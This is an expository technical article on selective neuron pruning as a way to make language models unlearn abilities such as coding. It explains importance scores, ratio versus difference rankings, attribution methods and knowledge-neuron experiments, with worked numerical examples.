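# Selective Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Language Models

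## Neurons, feed-forward layers and the aim of unlearning

Selective neuron pruning is a technique for removing one ability or body of knowledge from a trained language model by deleting some of its neurons. A researcher runs the model on text that shows the unwanted ability, such as computer code, and then on general text. The researcher then switches off the neurons that are much more active on the code. Ideally, the model becomes bad at code but stays about as good as before at everything else. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) introduced the method under the name selective pruning.

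### Inside a transformer layer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, and brings in a weighted mix of their contents. The feed-forward part processes each position separately.

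Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector, so the vector at any position is a running total of what the layers have contributed so far. Researchers call this total the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) organises its account of transformers around the residual stream, because addition lets an analyst trace what a single component contributed to a prediction.

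Most selective pruning happens in the feed-forward part, which computes

output = W_out · σ(W_in · z)

Here z is the incoming vector after a rescaling step. The matrix W_in turns it into a longer list of numbers, often four times the original length. The function σ then acts on each number separately. Common choices for σ are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and GELU, a smoother curve of similar shape. Finally, W_out brings the list back to the original length. Many models also add constants called biases, which gives W_out · σ(W_in · z + b_in) + b_out.

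Each entry in the long middle list belongs to one neuron, and the number that σ produces there is the neuron's activation. Write k_i for the i-th row of W_in and v_i for the i-th column of W_out. Leaving the biases aside, the same layer then becomes a sum over its m neurons:

a_i = σ(k_i · z)

output = a_1·v_1 + a_2·v_2 + … + a_m·v_m

A neuron therefore has a fixed input vector k_i and a fixed output vector v_i, and only the activation a_i changes from token to token. To delete the neuron, Pochinkov and Schoots set its row of W_in, its entry in b_in and its column of W_out to zero. The term a_i·v_i disappears. The other m − 1 terms keep exactly the values they had, since each depends on z and on its own weights but not on any other neuron in the layer. (Zeroing the input row alone would not be enough in a model with biases: the neuron would go on adding the constant σ(b_i)·v_i at every token.)

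The effect of deleting a neuron is known exactly only within its own layer. Later layers receive a different running total and compute different activations from it, so the effect on the model's behaviour has to be measured and can't be deduced from the missing term alone.

The case for deleting single neurons rests on σ. Without it, the layer would be W_out · W_in · z, and inserting any rotation R and its inverse, W_out · R⁻¹ · R · W_in · z, would leave the output unchanged. Every neuron would become a different mixture of the original ones, and no mixture would be better than another. σ removes this freedom because it acts on each number separately. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are more likely to be meaningful than arbitrary directions. This is only a tendency, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

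Attention has something similar to neurons. Several attention heads work in parallel, each computing lists of numbers called value vectors, and an output matrix turns the weighted mix of these vectors into an update. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) treats each dimension of that mix as an activation that scales one column of the output matrix, as in the feed-forward sum. One can score and delete these attention neurons too. However, σ is not applied between the value vectors and the output matrix, so the argument about rotations gives no reason to expect each attention neuron to have its own meaning.

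### The gated version in recent models

Many newer models use a feed-forward layer with an extra matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several such designs, and one of them, SwiGLU, became widespread:

output = W_down · [Swish(W_gate · z) ⊙ (W_up · z)]

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and Swish(x) is x times the sigmoid of x, a smooth curve close to ReLU. Shazeer cut the number of neurons in the gated layers by a third to keep the number of parameters equal, and models with gated layers still predicted held-out text better than those with plain ones. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families adopted the design, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

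A gated layer's output is still a sum over neurons, so deleting a neuron still removes one term. Each gated neuron has two input vectors, g_i from W_gate and u_i from W_up, and its activation is Swish(g_i · z) × (u_i · z). Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that this activation can be strongly negative, whereas a ReLU neuron's never is. When it is negative, the neuron subtracts its output vector from the residual stream, and a score that counts only positive activations would miss this. This difference matters when interpreting the evidence, because Pochinkov and Schoots ran their main language-model experiments on OPT, Galactica, Pythia and RoBERTa, which have plain ReLU or GELU layers, and tried a gated model, LLaMA 2, only for removing toxicity.

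Mixture-of-experts models split a feed-forward layer into many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token through only a few. In the models that *ParGLU* (2026) describes, most layers have 20 experts, of which each token uses three, plus one that all tokens share. A neuron inside an expert has no activation for tokens that are not sent to that expert, so anyone averaging its activations has to decide whether to count those tokens as zeros.

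### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

The idea that a neuron might be related to a recognisable subject comes largely from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, and does not follow from the algebra alone. They read each input vector k_i as a key, which matches some pattern in the text, and each output vector v_i as the value stored under that key. The formula for a feed-forward layer is the same as that of an earlier device, the neural memory, except that the layer's weights need not sum to one.

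They tested this interpretation on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer, 160 in all, and for each one retrieved the 25 passages from the training data that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the passages, and found at least one for every neuron. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. In general, neurons in the lower layers responded to surface features such as a shared last word, and those in the upper layers to topics.

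The values also fit, though less closely. Geva and colleagues converted each output vector into a ranking of next tokens and compared the top-ranked token with the one that followed the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in the lower layers, but in the upper layers they matched up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove a subject by removing neurons, but the same paper contains reasons for caution. The students found 3.6 patterns per neuron on average, so a neuron rarely responded to only one pattern. They also saw only the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, so their findings don't show what a neuron contributes at the far more numerous tokens where its activation is moderate. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at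 least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single neuron in it. Most outputs therefore combined contributions from many neurons, and removing a few large contributions may not remove a skill that depends on hundreds of small ones.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) nevertheless used this interpretation in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* to look for individual facts, such as the capital of Ireland, in a handful of feed-forward neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots cite it as their reason for pruning the middle of the feed-forward layer. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared these memories with the features extracted by sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that re-express a model's activations in more readable units. It found only a small gap in interpretability.

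### Two aims under one name

Cao and Yang coined the term "unlearning" in 2015 for systems that could forget particular data on request. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation soon provided a reason to want such systems. Its Article 17 lets people demand that companies erase their personal data, and machine-learning researchers often take the article to cover models trained on that data as well. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this interpretation is still disputed. They also stress that a model, unlike a database, has no row that holds a given person's record.

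The natural standard was therefore a comparison. Let D be the training data, S the records to forget, and A the training procedure. Unlearning succeeds if the edited model is statistically indistinguishable from A(D \ S), a model trained from scratch without S. Since retraining a large model is very expensive, most definitions accept an approximation. For every set R of possible models, they require

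P[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε · P[edited model in R] + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell the two apart.

A model can meet this standard perfectly without losing any ability. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a shape classifier whose forget set contains two circles and a star. After retraining without these three examples, the model still recognises the two circles, because many other circles remain in the data, and fails only on the star. This is the right result if the owner of those two circles wanted them deleted, but it is useless if the aim was a model that cannot recognise circles.

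For that second aim, the forget set is only a sample of the ability to be removed, and the standard of comparison is a model that never saw any example of that ability. Triantafillou and colleagues propose reserving "unlearning" for this aim and calling the deletion of records "untraining". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, propose nearly the reverse. They want "machine unlearning" to mean only the deletion of records, and work on dangerous capabilities to go under other names, such as suppression. The terminology remains unsettled, but both papers distinguish deleting specified data from removing an ability. Selective pruning aims to remove an ability. Pochinkov and Schoots say explicitly that they mean the removal of ability on a dataset that exemplifies a behaviour, such as toxicity, or a skill, such as coding.

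The aim of unlearning determines which tests are informative. A membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data, is a sensible way to check whether records have been deleted. It is weak evidence that a skill has been removed, since the attack may fail to detect that a model was trained on particular programs even though the model still programs well. Comparing the model with a retrained one is also hard when the target is a skill. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude very general capabilities from their definition because these can arise from many kinds of training example and don't correspond to any natural subset of the data.

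Pruning studies mostly test unlearning by measuring how badly the edited model performs. Yoon and colleagues object that poor performance on a chosen set of questions shows only that the model's outputs have changed. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, also consider it unresolved whether current methods remove knowledge or only stop the model from expressing it. Pruning does delete weights, but the remaining neurons may be enough for the ability to return with further training, an effect called relearning.

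### Forget set, retain set and two measures

When unlearning is used to delete records, the forget set is part of the training data and the retain set is the rest. In selective pruning, both are samples, and neither has to come from the model's own training data. The forget set contains examples of the ability to remove, and the retain set represents everything the model should still be able to do. Pochinkov and Schoots mostly used code from GitHub as the forget set and the Pile, a large collection of general text, as the retain set. About a tenth of the Pile is itself code, so they filtered out the text labelled as coming from GitHub. They also tried to remove Python while keeping programming in general, which is a harder pairing. The retain set deserves as much care as the forget set, because the score does not protect abilities missing from it.

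"Selective Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Language Models" measures its results with top-1 next-token accuracy and perplexity. Top-1 next-token accuracy is the share of positions at which the model's most probable token is the one that actually follows. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct token, and higher is worse. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. Perplexity can change while accuracy stays the same. If the probability of each correct token falls from 0.9 to 0.4 but the token still ranks first, perplexity rises from 1.1 to 2.5 and accuracy is unchanged.

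Raw accuracy also differs between kinds of text. Before any pruning, OPT-1.3B, a model from Meta with 1.3 billion parameters, scored about 70% on code and 51% on the Pile, so the useful comparison is between the drops in accuracy after pruning. Some correct predictions are trivial, such as line breaks and commas, so Pochinkov and Schoots also computed accuracy without the 50 most common tokens.

### From pruning for size to pruning for unlearning

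Pruning is much older than its use for unlearning. Engineers normally prune a network to make it smaller or reduce the compute it needs, so they look for parts they can remove without harm, such as a neuron that stays near zero on all text. Deleting that neuron is useless for unlearning because it changes nothing. Unlearning requires removing neurons that matter a great deal to the unwanted ability. Much pruning for size also removes individual weights, wherever they lie, whereas Pochinkov and Schoots remove whole neurons because they want to learn whether abilities separate at that level, not to make the model smaller.

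Selective pruning first runs the model on the forget set and the retain set and records each neuron's activations. Pochinkov and Schoots used 100,000 next-token predictions and kept running averages instead of storing every activation. The method then gives each neuron a differential score, which in their work is the ratio of its importance on the forget set to its importance on the retain set. It deletes the highest-scoring neurons, for example the top 2% of feed-forward neurons, and measures accuracy and perplexity on both sets. It then either stops or repeats the process, starting by recording the pruned model's activations. The method needs no gradients or retraining, and a single NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card was enough for all their experiments.

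## Scoring neurons by activation on forget and retain data

A neuron's differential score depends on how its roughly 100,000 recorded activations are summarized. Pochinkov and Schoots use an importance function, which reduces the neuron's activations on one dataset to a single number.

### Four importance functions

Suppose a neuron has activations a_1, …, a_N over the N tokens of a dataset, with mean ā. Pochinkov and Schoots tested four functions:

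I_freq = (number of tokens with a_t > 0) / N

I_abs = (1/N) · Σ |a_t|

I_rms = √[(1/N) · Σ a_t²]

I_std = √[(1/N) · Σ (a_t − ā)²]

The frequency I_freq is based on the idea that a neuron affects the output only when its activation is nonzero. The mean absolute activation I_abs and the root mean square I_rms also account for the activation's magnitude, and I_rms gives large values extra weight by squaring them. The argument for the standard deviation I_std comes from information theory. A neuron whose activation never changes provides later layers with no information about the text, however large that activation is.

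The four scores can disagree sharply. For example, a spiky neuron with an activation of 5 at one token in a hundred and zero elsewhere has the same I_abs, 0.05, as a constant neuron that always outputs 0.05. The constant neuron is a hundred times more important by frequency (1 against 0.01), but the spiky neuron is ten times more important by root mean square (0.5 against 0.05). The constant neuron has no importance by standard deviation.

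Deleting a neuron with output vector v changes the layer's output at token t by a_t·v, so the average squared size of the change is I_rms² times the squared length of v. If the neuron is instead frozen at its mean activation ā, the average is I_std² times the squared length of v. I_std is therefore a natural measure of the information lost, but because I_rms² = ā² + I_std², it understates how much deleting the neuron changes the output when ā is far from zero.

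### Zero as the resting value

Pochinkov and Schoots measure activations from zero because most lie near it. They assume that a neuron outputs zero, which carries no information, for most inputs and departs from zero only when a relevant pattern appears. This assumption fits ReLU neurons well and GELU neurons slightly less well, because GELU turns moderately negative inputs into small negative outputs, down to about −0.17.

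These small negative values can affect which neurons are selected. *UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) removed classes from image classifiers by repeatedly shrinking the units with the highest mean activation on the forget images. In a vision transformer with GELU neurons, most neurons in the late layers had a negative mean, so the method ran out of neurons with positive means and selected negative ones. Shrinking these moved their means towards zero, which raised their scores, so the method selected them again in every round. Taking absolute values, as I_abs does, would prevent this loop, but the sign was only part of the problem. When the method counted only positive outputs, it still failed to remove the class. Scoring each neuron by its contribution to the class's output worked much better, and this is closer to gradient-based attribution than to a plain activation score.

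Attention neurons fit the assumption worst. They have no σ, so their activations can take either sign, and Pochinkov and Schoots therefore dropped the frequency function for them. The activation distributions of most still had a sharp spike at zero, but many also had heavy tails or two separate peaks, like that of one neuron they plotted from the second layer of OPT-125M.

Suppose a two-peaked neuron's activation is always −1 or +1. On general text it takes each value half the time, and on code it is +1 for 90% of tokens. Its activation clearly differs between code and general text, but its I_abs and I_rms are 1 on both, and its I_std is lower on code (0.6) than on general text (1). Pruning based on any of these three functions would therefore leave the neuron in place. Deleting it would also set its activation to zero, a value it never normally takes.

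### Choosing a function and a sample size

To compare the scoring functions, Pochinkov and Schoots pruned several models in 50 steps of 2% and recorded the largest gap between the drops in accuracy on code and on the Pile. The choice of function hardly mattered for OPT's feed-forward neurons, but it mattered a good deal for Galactica's. I_abs did well most consistently across feed-forward and attention neurons, so they made it their default.

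The case for preferring I_abs is not strong. When Pochinkov and Schoots reversed the task, forgetting the Pile and retaining code, the ranking of the functions changed and I_abs was no longer the best for feed-forward neurons. For attention neurons, selecting by some of the scores did worse than deleting neurons at random. They take the variation as a sign that better functions may exist.

They also tried samples of 1,000 to 1,000,000 token predictions. Larger samples made the pruning more selective but took proportionally longer, so they settled on 100,000. They cut each text off at 1,000 tokens to include more texts. Even so, rarely active neurons are hard to measure. A neuron that is active once in 10,000 tokens will be active about ten times in the sample, and chance typically shifts that count by a third. The error is larger if its activations cluster in a few documents.

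Another option was to compare the two distributions of activations directly with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. Pochinkov and Schoots rejected it because it doesn't indicate on which dataset the neuron is more active. For example, assume that activations follow normal distributions centred on zero, and compute the divergence of the code distribution from the general-text one:

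- A neuron with a standard deviation of 1.5 on code and 1 on general text gets 0.22.
- A neuron with a standard deviation of 1 on code and 3 on general text gets 0.65.

The neuron that matters more for general text would be pruned first. KL divergence also takes a lot of compute and is hard to estimate for distributions without a simple shape, such as those with two peaks.

### The ratio score

For a neuron n, the score that Pochinkov and Schoots use is

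Score(n) = I_forget(n) / (I_retain(n) + ε)

where ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. It can do much more than that. The table compares three invented neurons by their mean absolute activations on the two sets.

| Neuron | Forget | Retain | Ratio, ε = 0 | Ratio, ε = 0.01 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 7.3 | 0.7 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 1.24 | 0.4 |
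| C | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 1.8 | 0.019 |

With ε = 0, the nearly inactive neuron C ranks first. With ε = 0.01, it falls well behind A because ε is ten times larger than C's activation on the retain set. The constant acts as a threshold below which a lower retain importance no longer raises a neuron's score much. This is useful because C's ratio depends on a retain importance so small that sampling error could easily halve or double it. Subtracting retain importance from forget importance, instead of dividing, ranks A first, B second and C last.

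One advantage of the ratio over the difference is that, with ε = 0, it does not depend on how a neuron is scaled. In a ReLU layer, one can double a neuron's input vector and bias and halve its output vector without changing what the network computes. This doubles the neuron's activations and its difference score but leaves its ratio the same. The importance functions also ignore the length of the output vector, which cancels out in the ratio. If C's output vector were fifty times as long as A's, C would contribute more than A on the forget set despite its low activation. A difference score could account for this by multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector.

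### When to rank by ratio and when by difference

The better ranking depends on what limits the pruning. Suppose that deleting neuron i reduces the unwanted ability by f_i and the retained abilities by r_i, that these effects add up across deleted neurons, and that the importances measure them correctly. A researcher who will accept total damage of at most R to the retained abilities then wants to

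maximise Σ f_i over the deleted neurons, subject to Σ r_i ≤ R

This is the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. The standard greedy solution takes items in order of value per unit of weight, here f_i / r_i. It would be optimal if one could delete fractions of neurons. With whole neurons, it falls short of the optimum by less than the value of the first neuron that doesn't fit, which is negligible when there are thousands. In the example, a limit of R = 0.2 leads to deleting C and then A, for a total effect of 0.82 on the unwanted ability. Deleting C first uses only 0.001 of the limit, which leaves room for A.

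*Knapsack Pruning with Inner Distillation* (2020) applies the same reasoning to pruning for size. It deletes channels from an image network to meet a limit on computation, aiming to change the network's loss as little as possible.

If the limit is instead on the number of neurons deleted, each deletion counts equally toward it, regardless of the damage. The best neurons to delete are then those with the highest weighted difference, f_i − λ·r_i, where λ is the amount of forgetting that would make up for one unit of damage. If the researcher can delete only one neuron, A is the best choice at λ = 1. At λ = 0.5, B is better, with a score of 1.2 against A's 0.75. C is best only when λ is above about 7.9.

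A neuron has a positive weighted difference exactly when its ratio exceeds λ, so cutting off the difference at zero and the ratio at λ selects the same neurons. At λ = 1, both rankings place every neuron with f_i > r_i ahead of all the others. Pochinkov and Schoots compared importance functions by the largest gap between forgetting and damage. If effects added up, deleting exactly those neurons would give the largest possible gap under either ranking, so this measure could not distinguish the two. The order matters if pruning stops earlier, as it usually would in practice. Pochinkov and Schoots rank by ratio but delete a fixed number of neurons per step, so the early steps could delete mostly neurons like C and barely reduce the unwanted ability.

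Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, compared the two scores directly, though in an image classifier and with importances based on gradients. To delete 5,000 random training images, they reset the highest-scoring channels, up to 30% of all parameters, then retrained those channels on the remaining images. The target was the accuracy of a model retrained from scratch, which classified 86.3% of the deleted images correctly. The difference score came close, at 85.8%. The ratio score, with ε = 0.00000001, left accuracy at 90.2%, so the model had forgotten too little. The researchers suggest that the ratio selected channels with tiny retain scores even when those channels mattered little to the deleted images.

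This is the problem with neuron C, and as the argument above predicts, it arose under a limit on how much of the network to edit. The experiment doesn't show that differences are better for language models, particularly when the limit is on the damage done.

When scoring neurons by a ratio, it is safer to select a fixed share of them by rank than to select every neuron above a fixed threshold, because the best threshold can vary widely between datasets. Muizz and colleagues tuned Selective Synaptic Dampening, which edits parameters whose importance ratio exceeds a threshold, on three image datasets with 10, 20 and 100 classes. The best thresholds were 8, 15 and 50, and a threshold tuned on two of the datasets could fail badly on the third.

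### Why effects may not add up

The knapsack argument assumes that each neuron's effect doesn't depend on which others have been deleted, which is false when neurons are redundant. If two neurons supply the same information and either is enough, the model loses the ability only when both are deleted. Pochinkov and Schoots recalculate the scores after every step partly because earlier research found that other parts of a model can compensate when one part is removed. When they calculated the scores only once and kept deleting further down the same list, accuracy on code sometimes rose in the late stages, even though they were still deleting neurons chosen for their importance to code.

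Accuracy is not additive either. A prediction counts as correct as long as the correct token scores highest, so deleting two neurons together may cause an error even if deleting either one alone would not.

Pruning can also cause sudden damage. In LLaMA 2, Pochinkov and Schoots deleted 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in one step, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. After a second step of the same size, the score was 0% and perplexity had risen from about 8 to more than 100,000. They suspect that the second step removed a few feed-forward neurons with very large activations that the rescaling of the residual stream depended on. Whether those neurons were critical individually or only in combination, their activation ratios did not predict the damage.

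In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) likewise argue that neurons work together and serve several purposes. They found that two neurons in Gemma-2B that were highly active on programming keywords were also active on numbers. A score gives such a neuron a single number covering both uses, and deleting the neuron removes both.

### Other activation scores

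Li and colleagues rank neurons by μ_f − μ_r, the mean activation on the forget set minus the mean activation on the retain set. They use this ranking to choose neurons for Neuron Adjust, which shifts activations instead of deleting neurons. The means keep their signs, so this score would detect the two-peaked neuron described earlier, whose mean is 0.8 on code and 0 on general text.

However, they take the means before the activation function σ, which can exaggerate a difference. A shift from −3 to −1 counts as 2, although Swish turns these inputs into −0.14 and −0.27, which differ by only 0.13. A neuron scores zero if its mean doesn't change on code, even if its values vary more widely.

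**TF-IDF.** Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Unlearning via Class-Discriminative Pruning*, borrowed a score from text search to remove classes from image networks. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) ranks a word highly for a document if it is common there and rare in other documents. They treat each channel as a word and each image class as a document. For channel j and target class u,

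TF = (mean activation of j on u) / (sum of the mean activations of all channels in the layer on u)

IDF = log[(1 + number of classes) / (1 + number of classes on which j is at least as active as the layer's average channel)]

and the score is TF × IDF. With ten classes and natural logarithms, IDF is 1.70 for a channel that is prominent only on the target class, 0.61 if it is prominent on five classes, and exactly zero if it is prominent on all ten. The score needs only average activations for each class. This suited the setting of Wang and colleagues, in which the training images stay on users' devices and a central server never sees them.

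In a small residual network trained on ten classes, pruning the channels selected by the score cut accuracy on the target class from 91.5% to zero, but also cut accuracy on the other nine from 83.3% to 20.8%. Fine-tuning on those nine classes then raised their accuracy to 86.4%. The final result therefore depends at least as much on the fine-tuning as on the choice of channels.

**Forget data only.** Some methods ignore the retain set when scoring. A forget-only score would rank neuron B first in the table, although B is nearly as active on the retain set. Muizz and colleagues found this to be a modest problem in a network with ten classes. The quarter of the last block's channels most active on the forget class carried 84% of the activation on that class and only 19% of the activation on the others. With 100 classes sharing the same number of channels, the figures were 64% and 25%. Forget-only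 scores are likely to be less selective in a language model, because its neurons serve far more than 100 purposes.

Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, use a different forget-only score, based on variance. In each of the last four layers, they average the layer's output over all tokens of each forget example, then select the coordinates whose averages vary most between examples. These coordinates, which they call neurons, belong to the residual stream rather than being feed-forward neurons. Small trained networks then control how much the selected coordinates are suppressed at each token. The retain set is used only in training these networks.

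They reason that a coordinate that barely changes between examples of a concept is unlikely to encode it. This is plausible for a set of separate facts, since the coordinate must take different values for different facts, but less convincing for a skill. A neuron with an activation of 3 on every code sample and 0 on everything else would be an ideal target, yet it would have no variance within the forget set.

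Some coordinates might also have high variance on any text. To test this, Prenkaj and colleagues ran the selection once on 40 forget examples and once on 40 retain examples, keeping the top 5% each time. Of the coordinates selected on forget data, 27% were also selected on retain data for Llama 3.1 8B, 38% for DeepSeek 7B, 46% for Phi-3 Mini and 59% for Qwen2.5 7B. They conclude that most of the selected coordinates are specific to the forget set.

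This interpretation is generous, because two independent random selections would overlap by only 5%. Much of the selection therefore reflects general variability, and most of the coordinates selected for Qwen are shared. Part of the remaining mismatch may be noise, since even two samples of forget data would not produce identical lists. A control experiment supports the score better. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen coordinates in the same layers left the models close to their original performance on the forget set. Variance therefore finds coordinates that matter, but the evidence that they matter specifically to the forgotten material is weaker.

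### The retain set determines what the score protects

Some forget material may remain in the retain set, as code does in the Pile. This affects the ranking less than one might expect. If a share p of the retain tokens resembles the forget set, a neuron whose true ratio is Q gets, with I_abs and ε = 0, a score of

1 / [p + (1 − p)/Q]

At p = 0.1, a ratio of 8 falls to 4.7 and no score can exceed 10, but the neurons' ranking stays the same. The main harm is to the evaluation, because a model that has lost its ability to code will also do worse on the retain set.

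Diluting a valuable ability is more dangerous. I_retain is an average over tokens, so the score protects each ability roughly in proportion to its share of the retain set. Suppose a neuron has a mean activation of 1 on both code and mathematics and 0.02 on all other text. If mathematics makes up 1% of the retain set, the neuron's ratio is about 34 and pruning will probably remove it. If mathematics makes up 30%, the same neuron's ratio is about 3, so the score depends on the researcher's choice of text as well as on the model. One remedy is to calculate a separate retain importance for each ability and use the largest. TF-IDF similarly counts classes equally, however many images each one has.

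Abilities similar to the unwanted one seem most at risk, because they are likely to share neurons with it. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues tested for this damage using the remaining image most similar to each deleted one within the same class. On these images, the edited model was 0.31 percentage points less accurate than one retrained from scratch when neurons were chosen by a forget-only score, and 0.04 points less accurate with the difference score. Across the whole retain set the gaps were 0.49 and 0.11 points, so the damage was no greater on the similar images. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the retained images restores accuracy more easily on typical examples than on unusual ones. Selective pruning does not include this fine-tuning, so how well it protects similar abilities depends on the score and on the text chosen to represent those abilities.

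## Scoring neurons by their effect on the model's answer

Activation scores identify neurons that respond to a subject, but the model's output may not depend on them. A neuron that is very active on code might have an output vector that hardly affects the next token, or other neurons might supply the same information. Attribution scores instead estimate how much each neuron contributes to a particular output, such as the correct answer to a question.

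### Selectivity and importance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the most selective units in image classifiers were also the most important. For each unit, they computed

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean on all other classes. This index is closely related to the ratio score. If Q is μ_max divided by μ_rest, selectivity equals (Q − 1)/(Q + 1), so a higher ratio always means higher selectivity.

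They then zeroed one unit at a time and measured the network's test loss. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from zeroing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so zeroing the more selective units tended to do less damage.

These correlations are weaker evidence against selective pruning than they might seem, because they are based on the loss over all classes, whereas unlearning depends on the loss for the unwanted class. Deleting a unit that only one class in ten needs can ruin performance on that class and still raise the overall loss less than deleting a unit that all ten classes use.

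Zeroing units one at a time also misses the importance of units that duplicate each other. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests this redundancy as one reason why earlier results conflicted, since selectivity seemed useless when researchers deleted single units but beneficial when they deleted many together. Leavitt and Morcos instead penalised selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they found that selectivity was largely unnecessary and that reducing it sometimes improved performance. A network therefore doesn't have to develop dedicated units for each class, although one that has them may still depend on them.

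### Integrated gradients

Dai and colleagues studied BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks, using prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". Let P(a) be the probability of the correct answer when a researcher fixes one feed-forward neuron's activation at a, and let a* be the neuron's normal activation on this prompt. The attribution score is

Attr = a* · ∫₀¹ P′(α·a*) dα

where P′ is the derivative (gradient) of P. As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its normal value, and the integral adds up the resulting changes in probability. Dai and colleagues approximated it with m = 20 steps:

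Attr ≈ (a*/m) · [P′(a*/m) + P′(2a*/m) + … + P′(a*)]

Using a single gradient at the normal activation would take less computation but can be badly misleading. Suppose that P(a) = sigmoid(3a − 3) and a* = 3. Raising the activation from 0 to a* raises the probability from 0.05 to almost 1, but the curve is nearly flat at a*, so multiplying the gradient there by the activation gives only 0.02. The 20-step sum gives 0.94, close to the true difference of 0.95.

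For one neuron, the exact integral is P(a*) − P(0), by the fundamental theorem of calculus, so the score is how much the probability falls when only that neuron is zeroed. Gradients save time because they can score many neurons at once. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, scaled all the activations in a layer up from zero together, so one 20-step run scored the whole layer. The scores then add up to the effect of zeroing the entire layer, but a single score no longer equals the effect of zeroing one neuron.

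### Knowledge neurons in BERT

A neuron may score high on one prompt because of the prompt's wording rather than the fact it expresses. Dai and colleagues therefore used about nine differently worded prompts for each fact. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored more than 20% of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons shared by at least a set percentage of the fact's prompts, and called these knowledge neurons. They started this percentage at 70% and adjusted it in steps of five percentage points until facts had an average of two to five knowledge neurons each.

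The final average was 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864 feed-forward neurons in BERT. The procedure was designed to produce an average in that range, so the result is not evidence that BERT stores each fact in about four neurons.

Zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons cut the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. When Dai and colleagues selected neurons by raw activation instead of attribution and applied the same filter, zeroing them cut the probability by only 1.47%. The neurons found by attribution were also more specific. Two facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared an average of 0.09 neurons when selected by attribution and 1.92 when selected by raw activation.

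Raw activation did badly because it mostly selected neurons that are active on any text. The neurons it selected had a mean activation of 2.47 on web passages that mentioned both parts of the fact and 2.24 on random passages, compared with 0.49 and −0.02 for knowledge neurons. A score based on the ratio of the two means would hardly have selected these neurons, because their ratio is only about 1.1. The experiment therefore shows that attribution is better than raw activation, but not that it is better than a differential score.

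Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations. For each of four relations that often involve personal information, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the knowledge neurons for its facts and set their output vectors to zero.

| Erased relation | Perplexity on it, before → after | Change | Change on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | +106.6% | +1.1% |
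| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | +36.7% | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | +128.2% | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58.0 → 140.0 | +141.2% | +10.1% |

The edits were selective, but they mostly weakened the knowledge rather than erasing it. The model was already poor at predicting birthplaces before the edits, with a perplexity of 1,450, which means it typically gave the correct birthplace a probability of about 1 in 1,450. The model did best on citizenship, where the typical probability of the correct answer fell only from 1 in 28 to 1 in 38 after the edits.

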